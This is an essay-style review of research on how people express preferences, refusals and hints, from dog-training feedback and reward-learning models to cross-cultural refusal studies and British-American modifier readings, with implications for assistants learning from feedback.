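Of 39 participants, 36 gave feedback containing at least one such loop that was worth walking, judging by their own account of what dogs like. Feedback around the garden loop added up to 1.20 on average, where the largest possible treat counts as 1. Results were similar when the slider offered only physical consequences, such as shocks and biscuits (36 of 40 people), or only words (35 of 40). Those participants each judged isolated steps by many dogs. In an earlier study, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 37 people each trained a single dog over eight simulated days. Rewards for correct steps shrank as the dog improved, but 24 people still gave the loop a positive total on the last day. People who are punished also seem to think of punishment as a message. *Punishment is Organized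 around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports that they expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one.

The experiment is strong evidence against pure incentive-setting, at least when people are teaching a cartoon dog, but weaker evidence for any particular code. When the researchers grouped participants by their feedback, 15 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the action-signalling model predicts. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house, and the remaining eight followed neither pattern closely. Most of the 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task, so they hadn't misunderstood it. When one of them rewarded a step backwards along the path, they meant "good, you're on the path", but an action-signalling learner would interpret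 the reward as "yes, go back". All the participants had the same instructions and goal, so they differed in their convention, or feedback strategy.

### What teachers write when they can write anything

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let people teach in free text. They had 104 pairs, each a teacher and a learner, play ten rounds of a game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot to one corner of a screen and collect coloured shapes, each with a value between −10 and 10 that only the teacher could see. The teacher then sent chat messages. A classifier sorted the messages into three forms, and one round could contain more than one form.

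| Form | Example | Rounds containing it | What the words are about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Not a good move" | 63% | What the learner just did |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | 34% | The features mentioned |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | 6% | The actions mentioned |

Teachers used more description at first and shifted to praise as their learners improved. The small share of imperatives may be specific to the game, where it was easier to write that pink squares are valuable than to spell out the best route.

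Sumers and colleagues then built learners that infer the teacher's values with a linear regression:

ζ = f · w + noise

The sentiment score ζ measures how positive the words are. The vector w holds the value of each feature, such as being pink, and f records which features the message is about. After "good job", f counts the features of whatever the learner had just collected, so their values go up. After "I think Yellow is bad", f contains only yellow.

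The "literal" learner does only this. The "pragmatic" learner adds two rules inspired by Grice. It treats a message with no detectable sentiment as positive, so "pink circles" means that pink circles are good. It also lowers the value of features the teacher doesn't mention, assuming she would have mentioned anything important. Both rules are fixed, and the learner doesn't model what else the teacher might have written.

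Another 148 people then each taught one of the programs live. On average, the literal learner scored 34.7 percent of the maximum and the pragmatic one scored 42.8 percent. The researchers' statistical estimate of the gap was 7.8 points, with a 95 percent interval from 2.7 to 12.9. Human learners in the original pairs scored 44.3 percent, but unlike the programs, they had seen their scores during play. The rules helped most with descriptions. In a separate test using only descriptive feedback, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 percent and the literal one 40.6 percent.

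Both rules are guesses about a convention, and they worked because they suited most of these teachers. A teacher who writes only about mistakes might type "pink circles" to mean "you took the pink circles again", and the first rule would then treat the complaint as praise. A third program, a small neural network trained on the human pairs, scored 35.0 in live play. It improved markedly when its messages came from the whole pool of teachers instead of one teacher at a time, and the researchers suspected that individual styles were hurting its performance. That is plausible, but the pooled test also mixed game situations and scored the programs on different levels, so it doesn't isolate the effect of style.

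### Instructions and descriptions

Teachers in that game used several forms of feedback, and a second study examined when each one pays. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, imagined a guide advising mushroom pickers. A mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its texture. The guide can give an instruction ("take the spotted red one") or a description ("spotted is +1"). The picker uses the advice in the patch in front of them and perhaps in later patches that the guide can't see. If H is the total number of patches, the guide's utility for saying u is:

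U(u) = (1/H) × U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) × U_future(u)

U_present is the reward the picker can expect in this patch after hearing u, and U_future is the average of that expected reward over patches that might come later. When H is 1, an instruction is best because it names the right mushroom. As H grows, a description becomes better, since "spotted is +1" is still useful in a patch with no spotted red mushroom. In that patch, a literal listener who had heard only the instruction would choose at random.

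A pragmatic listener can run this backwards. An instruction suggests that the guide was thinking about the patch in view, and a description suggests that she was thinking further ahead. If the listener doesn't know H, it can infer H and the values w together, given the patch s, and then add up over H:

L1(w | s, u) ∝ Σ S1(u | w, s, H) × P(H) × P(w)

The researchers analysed 2,772 pieces of advice from 99 people, who chose from menus of instructions and descriptions. As predicted, participants favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for tourists visiting two or four. The researchers then gave the advice to different listeners, each of which made 25 further choices while also learning from experience. The last column shows how much less reward each listener earned over those choices than it would have earned by choosing perfectly.

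| Listener | Average reward in future patches | Reward lost over 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Inferring H was slightly better than knowing it on the first measure and slightly worse on the second. People didn't follow the theory exactly even when the listener knew the true H, and a listener that considers several values of H can accommodate some of those departures. Sumers and colleagues note that earlier work had found it safer to assume that a person isn't teaching. Their results suggest that a system may not need to make either assumption if the person's words contain clues about whether they are teaching.

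Compared with literal listening, the pragmatic listener that infers H gained 0.42 on instructions but lost 0.07 on descriptions, a loss that isn't visible in the averages. The modelled guide cares only about the picker's reward, so she'll say "spotted is +2" when the truth is +1 if the exaggeration leads to better picks. A listener that expects this hears "spotted is +1" and still assigns a fair probability to +2. But the participants, though they did want the picker to do well, almost always told the truth, and the listener would have done better to believe them.

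### How ordinary preference training compares

Developers of language models already use one part of this theory on a large scale. In ordinary preference training, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model that gives the answers rewards r₁ and r₂, so that the probability of picking the first is exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). They then train the language model to produce answers with high reward. This is the comparison formula of Jeon and colleagues with β set to 1. Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly, but start from the same formula.

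Training uses the same formula, but it normally produces one best-fitting reward function instead of a distribution over several, and it pools the annotators' choices. Suppose seven out of ten annotators pick the shorter of two answers. The fitted rewards then differ by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The difference would be the same if all ten leaned mildly towards short answers, if seven liked them and three didn't, or if all ten liked them but three thought the task was to pick the more thorough one. Only the last case is a disagreement about convention, and the fitted reward can't distinguish it from the other two.

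A user who clicks on one of two answers has little room to hint. When she types "thanks, that's helpful" or "it might be difficult", the comparison formula doesn't apply until someone decides which options she had and what each one stands for. Developers who simply label "thanks, that's helpful" as approval have built a literal listener. Murthy and colleagues used a cognitive model for a different purpose when they fitted the three-goal politeness model to language models' answers. They were studying the machine as a speaker, whereas interpreting feedback requires a model of the person.

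All of these methods let the person's preference vary, except pooled preference training, which fixes even that. Apart from the number of patches H in the mushroom study, they hold nearly everything about how she expresses the preference constant:

| Model | Assumed the same for every speaker | Free to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-rational choice (Jeon and colleagues) | The options, what each one stands for, and the noise level β for each kind of feedback | The reward function |
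| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | The strategy linking θ to actions, as if agreed beforehand | θ |
| Action-signalling learner (Ho and colleagues) | A reward marks a correct step and a punishment an incorrect one | The target behaviour |
| Literal and pragmatic learners in the shape game (Sumers and colleagues) | Word lists, the sentiment scale and, for the pragmatic learner, the two added rules | The value of each feature |
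| Pragmatic listener in the mushroom study (Sumers and colleagues) | Word meanings, the available phrases, β, and a willingness to exaggerate | The value of each feature, and H where the listener infers it |
| Ordinary preference training | The meaning of a choice, the noise level, and the reward function itself | Nothing |

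## Finding out how people differ in refusing, softening and hinting

In most of the models so far, every speaker follows the same rule for turning a preference into words. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much real speakers vary, and on whether they vary by language, upbringing, situation or temperament. Linguists have studied refusals especially closely, which helps with the scheduling assistant's problem.

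### Refusals on paper

In 1990, Leslie Beebe, Tomoko Takahashi and Robin Uliss-Weltz published a comparison of Japanese and American refusals that many later researchers copied. The participants were 20 Japanese speakers answering in Japanese, 20 Japanese speakers answering in English, and 20 Americans. Each filled in a discourse completion test, which describes a situation and leaves a blank for what the person would say. In each of the 12 situations, participants had to refuse a request, invitation, offer or suggestion from someone of higher, equal or lower status. The researchers then divided each answer into parts by function. For example, "I'm sorry, my sister is visiting, how about Sunday?" contains an apology, an excuse and an alternative.

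The Japanese and American speakers built their refusals from much the same parts but put them together differently. The Americans often opened with something warm, such as "I'd love to", while the Japanese speakers more often went straight to an apology or an excuse. The Japanese speakers also changed their refusals depending on whether the other person ranked above or below them, while the Americans responded more to whether the other person was an equal. The Americans tended to give specific excuses, and the Japanese speakers vague ones.

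Surprisingly, an assistant could misread a specific excuse more easily than a vague one. "I have something that morning" gives the listener no specific conflict to work around, so they will probably drop the matter. An American colleague may well hear "I'm at the dentist at ten" as a refusal, but an assistant could take it as a scheduling constraint and propose eleven.

The Japanese participants who answered in English kept much of the Japanese pattern, an effect linguists call pragmatic transfer. Takahashi and Beebe (1987) had already looked for it in written refusals from 20 native speakers of Japanese, 20 native speakers of English and 40 Japanese students writing in English. An assistant therefore can't infer a user's conventions from the language of a message, because a user may write flawless English and still refuse as she would in Japanese.

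Questionnaires like this make comparison easy, because everyone refuses the same things to the same people. But respondents write what they think they would say. Nobody pushes back or takes offence, and the blank has to contain words, so respondents can't hesitate, change the subject or pretend not to have heard. When Beebe and Martha Clark Cummings (1996) put the same request to some teachers by telephone and to others by questionnaire, the two groups' refusals had similar parts, but those on the telephone were longer and involved more hedging and negotiation. *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude* argues more broadly that self-report questionnaires often fail to reflect what people do, and that researchers should record everyday talk instead.

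The questionnaire's written refusals may resemble messages to a chat assistant more than everyday spoken conversation does, because respondents and users both compose a single turn without interruption. This is an advantage for someone building an assistant, although respondents, unlike users, had nothing at stake in their answers.

### Refusals on video

In *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023) analysed about 41 hours of video of everyday life among family, friends and neighbours, with 363 people speaking eight languages on five continents. They found 1,100 moments, or one every 2.3 minutes, when one person prompted another to help on the spot, for example by asking for a knife or struggling to reach a light switch. Averaged across the languages, people helped seven times as often as they refused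 and six times as often as they ignored the prompt.

The recordings contained 90 refusals:

| Language (place) | Refusals | Reason only | With "no" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cha'palaa (Ecuador) | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| English (UK and US) | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Italian (Italy) | 13 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Lao (Laos) | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Murrinhpatha (Australia) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Polish (Poland) | 19 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
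| Russian (Russia) | 13 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Siwu (Ghana) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| All | 90 | 57 | 16 | 17 |

"Other" covers replies like "Get your own knife!", questioning why the help is needed, and turning away. The word "no" or its equivalent appeared in at most a third of refusals in every language. Most people just gave a reason, such as "I'm busy", and left the asker to infer the refusal. English speakers did this too, so it would be a mistake to see the direct speaker in the scheduling example as a typical English speaker and the indirect one as a typical foreigner.

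A reason helps a listener recognize a refusal, because people who help hardly ever explain why they are helping. Suppose that helpers gave a reason in an invented figure of 2 percent of the 752 successful requests. That makes 15 cases, against 57 refusals that consisted of a reason alone. A listener who inferred a refusal from a reason alone would then be right about 79 percent of the time, even though refusals are rare. The assistant's case is harder because "it might be difficult" can also open a discussion of how to do the task, which seldom happens when somebody asks for a knife.

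Rossi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of culture on whether people gave a reason for refusing, but with 90 refusals they could easily have missed an effect. For example, none of the six Murrinhpatha refusals contained a "no". If speakers in that community said "no" in a third of their refusals, the chance of six without it would still be (2/3)⁶, or about 9 percent.

Two differences stood out, both in what people do when they aren't refusing. In most of the languages, people who helped usually did so without speaking, but English and Italian speakers were more likely to say something like "sure" first. Rossi and colleagues connect this with how people ask, since "Can you bring me a knife?" calls for an answer in a way that "Bring me a knife" does not. The odds that a Murrinhpatha speaker would ignore a request were about three times the average across the languages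 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 5.9). Joe Blythe, who recorded the Murrinhpatha speakers, speculates that ignoring people developed there as a way of coping with persistent demands for goods and services. An assistant that takes silence as consent, or as refusal, is therefore also assuming a convention.

The study covers small favours among people who know each other. The researchers left out work meetings and service encounters, so questionnaires are still needed to study how people refuse a manager's proposal. Conventions such as Persian *taarof*, in which a polite first refusal may really mean yes, could also be hard to detect in small requests, such as asking for a knife. The settings also differed by language, with much of the English material coming from around a university, the Polish from family homes, and the Murrinhpatha from outdoors.

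Japanese, which was not among the eight languages, has a conventional way to refuse by giving a reason. *Different Neural Responses for Unfinished Sentence as a Conventional Indirect Refusal* describes replies to invitations that amount to "since I'm busy that day", with the main clause left out. Japanese listeners can tell from the unfinished sentence that the speaker is refusing. A system that translates the reply as "I'm busy that day" loses that cue.

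### The pause before an answer

In spoken conversation, the time a person takes to answer is also a clue. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009) timed answers to yes-or-no questions in video recordings of ten languages to test anthropologists' reports that some cultures leave much longer silences than others. The average gap was 208 milliseconds. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, which reviews the results, reports extremes of 7 milliseconds for Japanese and 469 for Danish. Answers that confirmed what the question suggested came sooner than answers that denied it. Stivers and colleagues concluded that people everywhere avoid both gaps and overlaps, and that listeners are sensitive enough to tempo that a quarter of a second can feel like a fundamental difference in style.

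Later measurements widen the range somewhat. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average gap of 750 milliseconds over 62 questions and answers in Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language, although the methods differ too much for a strict comparison. At the short end, *Human turn-taking development* cites an average of 59 milliseconds between turns across 24 languages.

Kobin Kendrick and Francisco Torreira (2015) studied requests, offers and invitations in telephone calls. Most answers came promptly, whether welcome or not, but refusals and other unwelcome answers were much more common after gaps of over 700 milliseconds. A long pause is fairly good evidence that a refusal is coming, but a quick answer is only weak evidence against one.

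Roberts, Margutti and Takano tested whether listeners in different countries hear silence before a reply as a sign of unwillingness or disagreement, in *Judgments Concerning the Valence of Inter-Turn Silence Across Speakers of American English* (2011). Speakers of English, Italian and Japanese, each in their home country, heard versions of a telephone call between friends in which the silence before a reply lasted 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds. They rated how willing the person replying was to do what the friend asked, or how far that person agreed with the friend's opinion. In all three groups, ratings fell as the silence grew. The average ratings also differed between the groups, though part of that may come from habits in using rating scales. Japanese listeners were the most tolerant of long pauses and Italians the least.

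Japanese speakers gave the fastest answers in the recordings by Stivers and colleagues, but Japanese listeners were the most patient with slow answers in the experiment. People used to fast answers might be expected to be the least patient. The people and the kinds of question differed between the two studies, so the mismatch may be due to chance. It still suggests that the speed of a community's talk is a poor guide to how its members interpret silence.

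Listeners may also learn less from a long pause than from an explicit "no". *Never Say No… How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation* measured the N400, an electrical brain response that is larger when a word is unexpected. When the answer to a request, offer, proposal or invitation came after 300 milliseconds, "no" produced a larger N400 than "yes". After 1,000 milliseconds, the two answers produced equal responses. The longer pause seems to have led listeners to expect yes and no about equally, rather than to expect a no.

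Listeners also make allowances for language learners. In *Pause Length and Differences in Cognitive State Attribution*, Theresa Matzinger and colleagues played short exchanges to 100 Polish speakers. The person answering always agreed to the request, with words such as "Okay, I can give you a ride", but did so after either 0.2 or 1.2 seconds. A long pause made native speakers of Polish seem less willing, but it made no difference for Chinese people who were learning Polish. A pause reveals little about a learner's willingness if the learner always needs time to find the words. The University of Vienna's announcement, *New study*, reports that when the researchers reversed the roles, 100 Chinese listeners treated native speakers and Polish learners of Chinese in almost the same way.

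Listeners did not make this allowance when the same kinds of speaker answered quiz questions. A long pause made both learners and native speakers seem less knowledgeable. In the Polish experiment, the learners also spoke more slowly, taking 3.7 seconds per answer compared with 2.3 for native speakers, so listeners may have been reacting to their tempo rather than their accent. Because all the speakers were reading from a script, the experiments don't show whether the listeners' guesses about willingness would have been right. The results suggest that a voice assistant should consider a speaker's fluency before drawing any conclusion from a pause. In typed chat, a user who takes two minutes to reply may just have been away from the keyboard.

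### Telling less than one knows

The anthropologist Elinor Keenan challenged Grice more directly in *The Universality of Conversational Postulates* (1976), using her fieldwork in a Malagasy-speaking village in Madagascar. A villager who is asked where his mother is might say that she is either at home or at the market. By Grice's reasoning, the listener should infer that he doesn't know which. Keenan reported that villagers drew no such conclusion, because they did not expect one another to be fully informative. Everybody knew everybody's business, so news was scarce and having some brought prestige. People also feared being blamed if they committed themselves to a claim and it caused trouble.

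According to Keenan, how much information villagers held back depended on how important it was, who was asking, and whether the speaker was a man or a woman. They could therefore follow Grice's maxim of Quantity in one conversation and not in another.

Defenders of Grice reply that the maxims are defaults that other concerns can override. In an example from Grice's own lecture, a man is asked where a friend lives and says "Somewhere in the South of France", and the listener infers that he can't be more precise without saying something he lacks evidence for. Quality overrides Quantity in this case. In the village, fear of blame could also override Quantity, and the villagers would then share the maxim with everyone else but more often have a reason to break it.

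This reply may defend the principle, but it doesn't help a listener much. If speakers often have an unstated reason to be vague, a vague answer is weak evidence of ignorance, whether or not the speakers accept the maxim. The listener still has to know how often people who know the answer give a vague one, which differs between communities. Similarly, the pragmatic learner in the shape game would undervalue the best features if a teacher kept quiet about them.

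Keenan's evidence came from her own fieldwork in one community and included no counts. If her description is right, it shows that a whole community can differ in how informative it expects speakers to be, but it doesn't show how common such communities are.

### Hinting as a personal habit

Two people from the same village or office can also differ. In *Styles of Language Use* (1997), the psychologist Thomas Holtgraves treated indirectness as a personal trait and developed a questionnaire to measure it. The questionnaire separately scores how indirectly people speak and how much they look for indirect meanings in what others say. Koreans scored as more indirect than Americans on average, but scores also varied within each country.

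Two countries can differ in how indirect people are on average and still overlap a great deal. Suppose scores for indirectness in the two countries follow bell curves of equal width, with averages half a standard deviation apart. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread.) If we pick one person at random from each country, the person from the more indirect country will be the more indirect one only 64 percent of the time. A system that relied on nationality to judge who was more indirect would be wrong about more than a third of such pairs. This example is invented, but psychologists usually call a gap of that size medium.

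Another reason to keep the two scores separate is that a person who hints a lot may not be good at noticing hints, or may not look for them. If an assistant learns that a user refuses indirectly, it shouldn't conclude that she will understand if it refuses indirectly too.

Like any self-report, the questionnaire measures what people believe about themselves, and people who habitually hint may not know they do it. But people also differ in how they behave, as the dog trainers' feedback strategies showed.

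### High-context and low-context cultures

Many people who have taken a course in intercultural communication explain such differences with the anthropologist Edward Hall's distinction between high-context and low-context messages. In *Beyond Culture* (1976), Hall called a message high-context when most of the information is in the situation or in what the people already know, and low-context when most of it is in the words. His examples included twins who grew up together, who can leave most things unsaid, and two lawyers in a courtroom, who have to spell things out.

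Hall also applied the distinction to whole cultures. He placed the United States towards the low-context end, with the Germans, the German-speaking Swiss and the Scandinavians lower still, and China and Japan at the high end. He based this order on his own observations, experience and anecdotes. He did not measure how much people in these countries relied on context, and he gave no procedure that others could use to reach the same order. Textbooks nevertheless turned the idea into ranked lists of countries.

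Peter Cardon's *A Critique of Hall's Contexting Model* (2008) reviewed 224 articles published in business and technical communication journals between 1990 and 2006. Hall's theory was the most cited in articles on intercultural communication, but researchers had tested few of its claims empirically. Many of the claims they did test failed, particularly those about directness, which a builder would most want to use. *Beyond Culture or Beyond Control?* (2011), by Markus Kittler, David Rygl and Alex Mackinnon, found that studies that sorted countries into high-context and low-context mostly relied on inadequate evidence for the sorting, and that their results were mixed and often contradictory.

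Hall's description of messages holds up better against this criticism than his classification of countries. Twins do need fewer words than opposing lawyers, and a user who has worked with an assistant for a year will leave out things she spelled out in the first week. Narrower findings about groups are also still usable, such as the finding that Japanese speakers' written refusals change with who outranks whom. Because such a finding concerns one kind of reply in one kind of situation, a builder can check it there. A country's position on a list from "high" to "low" doesn't predict anything so definite, and two people from the same country may share as little background as the lawyers.

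### Talking to machines

Nearly all of this evidence comes from conversations between people. Anyone who uses it to interpret messages to an assistant has to assume that people keep the same conversational habits when the listener is a machine.

*Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), by Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney, gives some support to that assumption. Participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who answered on the same computer gave kinder ratings than those who answered on a different one. They were being tactful towards a machine that had no feelings, which fits the idea that softening is often a habit. But the programs of the 1990s had little in common with current assistants, and the study measured ratings, so it doesn't show whether people refuse or hint in their usual way.

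Other habits do seem to change. Abbaschian cites an experiment by Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie (2016) on repair, which means clearing up a misunderstanding, for example by asking "what do you mean?" or rephrasing. People started repair less often when they knew they were talking to an artificial agent, and worked hardest at mutual understanding when the exchange was most like meeting a person face to face. Their participants, too, used a much weaker kind of chatbot than today's, and people may now correct machines more readily because it is more often worth the effort.

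If both results carry over to conversations with an assistant, users will praise it more than it deserves and correct it less than it needs, so their feedback will make its work look better than it is. A user who says nothing after a wrong answer may have accepted it, or may have decided that explaining the problem would take longer than doing the job herself.

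## Choosing which parts of the model may vary between speakers

People differ in how they refuse, pause, hint and hold things back, but a model that let all of this vary freely would need more evidence than one user ever supplies. A builder therefore has to fix some parts of the speaker model for everyone and estimate the rest for each person or group. Fixing a part reduces the data needed, but if speakers do differ in that part, the model will attribute the difference to something else.

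### Six places where a convention can enter

**Word meanings.** Scontras and colleagues point out that the basic RSA model gives speaker and listener the same word meanings, and they describe extensions in which the listener infers the speaker's meanings along with her message. In *A model of rational interlocutors*, Wu and Cai (2026) describe an experiment in which British listeners heard words like "bonnet" and gave the first word that came to mind. For "bonnet", they thought of car engines more often when the speaker had a British accent, and of hats more often when she had an American one. Meanings take a lot of data to learn, because each word needs at least one number of its own, and learning what someone means by "bonnet" doesn't help with "quite".

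**Social weight.** The kind reviewer's social weight is a single number that affects every opinion she gives, so any of her opinions can help the listener estimate it if he has another way to know how good the work was. Lumer and Buschmeier's results suggest that the same person needs a different weight for a friend and for a boss she dreads, so the listener would have to estimate more than one weight per speaker.

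A model can let the effort of adding words vary between speakers, because extra words mean little from someone who adds them freely. When people hear "pick up the tall cup", they normally look at the tall cup sooner if there is also a short one, because the contrast explains why the speaker said "tall". In a 2011 experiment that Wu and Cai review, this effect vanished when listeners were told that the speaker had a language impairment and the speaker kept adding needless adjectives and calling things by the wrong names. A later study got the same result without telling listeners about an impairment. The model needs only one number per speaker if effort depends on length alone, but one for each phrase if effort depends on familiarity, as Terkourafi argues.

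**The alternatives a speaker would consider using.** Schuster and Degen, in *I know what you're probably going to say*, imagine two people talking about the weather. Both think "probably" is true above a 75 percent chance and "almost certainly" above 95 percent. The first uses both phrases, so when she says "it will probably snow", she suggests a chance between 75 and 95 percent. The second avoids "almost certainly", so when he says the same sentence, he could mean anything from 75 to 100 percent.

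Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*, found that inferences such as taking "some" to mean "not all" depend on how strongly people expect the unspoken alternative in that context. Across different pairs of words, this explanation worked only when the researchers counted alternatives by meaning instead of exact wording. For refusals, whether a speaker would ever refuse outright may therefore matter more than which words she would use.

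Avoidance is slow to detect because the evidence for it is the absence of a phrase. If a speaker says "no" in 5 percent of her refusals, a listener needs to hear 59 refusals to have a 95 percent chance of hearing at least one "no". An RSA model can treat a phrase that a speaker never uses as one with a very high cost, so the same parameter can represent both wordiness and avoidance.

**Assumed shared background.** In a 1987 study that Wu and Cai cite, people describing postcards of New York gave only the place names once they believed their partner was a New Yorker, and fuller descriptions otherwise. A user who writes "book the usual room" relies on shared background in the same way. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) covers smaller cases, such as which units and time expressions a language model should use once it has inferred the user's culture. Background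 has no fixed number of parameters, so the assistant has to learn it fact by fact, although one fact, such as where a person lives, can make many others likely.

Silence means different things from different users. One user writes only to complain, so her silence means the work was fine, while another praises good work and stops answering when she has given up. The model needs at least two rates for each person, which are how often they stay silent when satisfied and how often when dissatisfied. These rates are hard to estimate because the listener has to find out what the person thought when they said nothing.

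Wu and Cai add a parameter called fidelity, which measures how reliably a person's words match what she means. It can be mistaken for a convention. In one experiment they review, readers found "some people have noses with two nostrils" more sensible when they believed a non-native speaker had written it. When the researchers described two speakers as having moved from China, readers made this allowance only for the one described as having a strong accent. Readers seem to have been judging command of English, not nationality. An assistant making a similar allowance should therefore consider how fluently a user writes, and should estimate this separately from how polite she is.

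### What twenty examples can teach

Schuster and Degen measured how people adjust to one speaker's use of "might" and "probably". They first asked 420 people what an adult would tell a child who wanted a ball of a certain colour, such as blue, from a gumball machine, with the share of balls in that colour varying from 0 to 100 percent. The answers gave them a starting model of a typical speaker. They then ran two experiments, each with 80 new people, who watched video clips of one speaker (20 clips in the first experiment and 25 in the second). When 60 percent of the balls were the right colour, a cautious speaker said "You might get a blue one", while a confident speaker said "You'll probably get a blue one". Afterwards, participants expected the speaker to keep talking the same way.

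To find out what the participants had learned, the researchers simulated listeners who updated only the speaker's preferences for one phrase over another (the model's "costs"), only her word meanings, or both. Updating preferences alone predicted the answers poorly. Whether preferences needed to be updated along with meanings depended on the measure of fit. Updating only meanings explained slightly more of the variance than updating both (0.874 against 0.815 in the first experiment, 0.877 against 0.875 in the second), but updating both made the full set of answers far more probable. Schuster and Degen trust the probability of the answers more, because variance explained doesn't account for the uncertainty in a model's predictions.

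Twenty examples were therefore enough to shift people's expectations of a speaker, but participants could see the gumball machine in every clip, so they knew the facts the speaker was describing. An assistant rarely has this advantage, since it can't directly observe whether the user wants the meeting on Friday.

### British and American readings of "quite" and "very"

Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, asked which parts of the model have to differ between two countries. In their study, 23 people in the UK and 26 in the US read short scenes. In one, Amy thanks her friend Lisa for some baking tips and says, "You've been very helpful." Participants moved a slider to show how helpful Amy had found the tips. The scenes combined seven adjectives ("exhausted", "boring", "difficult", "concerned", "understandable", "impressive" and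 "helpful") with five modifiers ("slightly", "kind of", "quite", "very" and "extremely"). Everyone also rated each scene without the modifier, which made 70 ratings per person. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings to a common spread, then subtracted the rating without the modifier from the rating with it.

British and American participants ranked the modifiers in the same order, from "slightly" up to "extremely". But British participants took "quite" to be weaker than Americans did, by 0.28 standard deviations (p = 0.023), and "very" to be stronger by the same amount (p = 0.032). The other three modifiers showed no reliable difference. The evidence for an overall difference between the countries is fairly strong (p = 0.006), but the evidence for each word is weaker, because a few of the five might differ by chance.

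The difference in "quite" appeared only with negative adjectives such as "difficult" and "boring". The study therefore doesn't support the common belief that "quite helpful" is weaker praise from a Briton, although a sample this small could have missed the effect.

The second experiment replaced the conversation with a narrator who stated that the tips were very helpful, so nobody in the scene had a reason to be polite. Among 39 new participants, the gap closed for "very" but remained for "quite". This suggests that "quite" has a different literal meaning in the two countries, while the difference in "very" has more to do with conversation. Modifiers also seemed to shift the ratings slightly less than in dialogue, though the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.13). Machino and colleagues suggest that listeners look for a reason when a character goes to the trouble of adding a word, but may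 not do so with a narrator.

In the third experiment, 40 people rated how polite each remark was. Weakening a compliment with "slightly" or "kind of" made it less polite. The ratings helped predict how the first group had interpreted the remarks. But the two countries' ratings were highly correlated, and using separate ratings for each country did not significantly improve the predictions once the analysis accounted for each pairing of modifier and adjective (p = 0.60).

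### Nine versions of the model

The researchers then fitted an extension of the politeness model of Yoon and colleagues to the 3,430 ratings from the first experiment. The speaker's utility is:

U(w; s) = φᵢ × ln L0(s | w) + φₛ × Uₛ(w) − C(w)

Here w is the remark and s is the true degree, for example how helpful the tips were. Uₛ(w) is how polite the remark is, taken from the third experiment, and C(w) is the penalty for adding a modifier. The weights φᵢ and φₛ measure how much the speaker cares about informing and about being polite. Each modifier, like the plain adjective, is true between a lower and an upper threshold on the scale of degrees, which makes 12 thresholds. With the penalty and the two weights, the model has 15 parameters. A pragmatic listener infers the degree from the remark, as L1 did with the coloured shapes.

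Each version of the model allowed some parameters to differ between the two countries. Log loss measures how badly a version predicts the ratings. More parameters always allow a lower log loss, so two common scores correct for this by doubling the log loss and adding a penalty for each parameter. The penalty is 2 in the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the natural logarithm of the number of observations, about 8.1 here, in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Lower is better for all three measures.

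| May differ between the UK and the US | Parameters | Log loss | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 11250 | 22530 | 22622 |
| Social weight | 16 | 11250 | 22532 | 22629 |
| Weight on informing | 16 | 11244 | 22520 | 22618 |
| Cost of a modifier | 16 | 11248 | 22529 | 22627 |
| Cost and weight on informing | 17 | 11236 | 22507 | 22611 |
| Meaning of "quite" | 17 | 11226 | 22485 | **22590** |
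| Meaning of "very" | 17 | 11227 | 22489 | 22593 |
| All meanings | 27 | 11219 | 22491 | 22656 |
| Everything | 30 | **11194** | **22448** | 22631 |

Letting everything vary between countries gives the best AIC. Letting only "quite" vary gives the best BIC, and the full model has a worse BIC than a model with no differences between countries. Both scores therefore favor including some difference, but they differ on how much the data can support. Under BIC, the stricter score, the 3,430 ratings justify only two extra parameters.

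BIC depends on what counts as an observation. The published values count each rating. If we count the 49 people instead, the penalty falls to about 3.9 per parameter and the full model also wins on BIC. But both calculations ignore the similarity among one person's 70 ratings, so a few participants with unusual habits could look like a national difference. Letting "quite" vary is the safer choice, because that model beats the one with no differences under either penalty.

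The nine versions leave out an obvious compromise, a model with 19 parameters in which "quite", the cost and the weight on informing all vary. If the improvements from the two smaller models added up, it would have a log loss of 11212 and a BIC of about 22579, better than any model in the table. The improvements may well overlap, but for a builder with similar data, this version is worth trying before deciding whether to let two numbers vary or fifteen.

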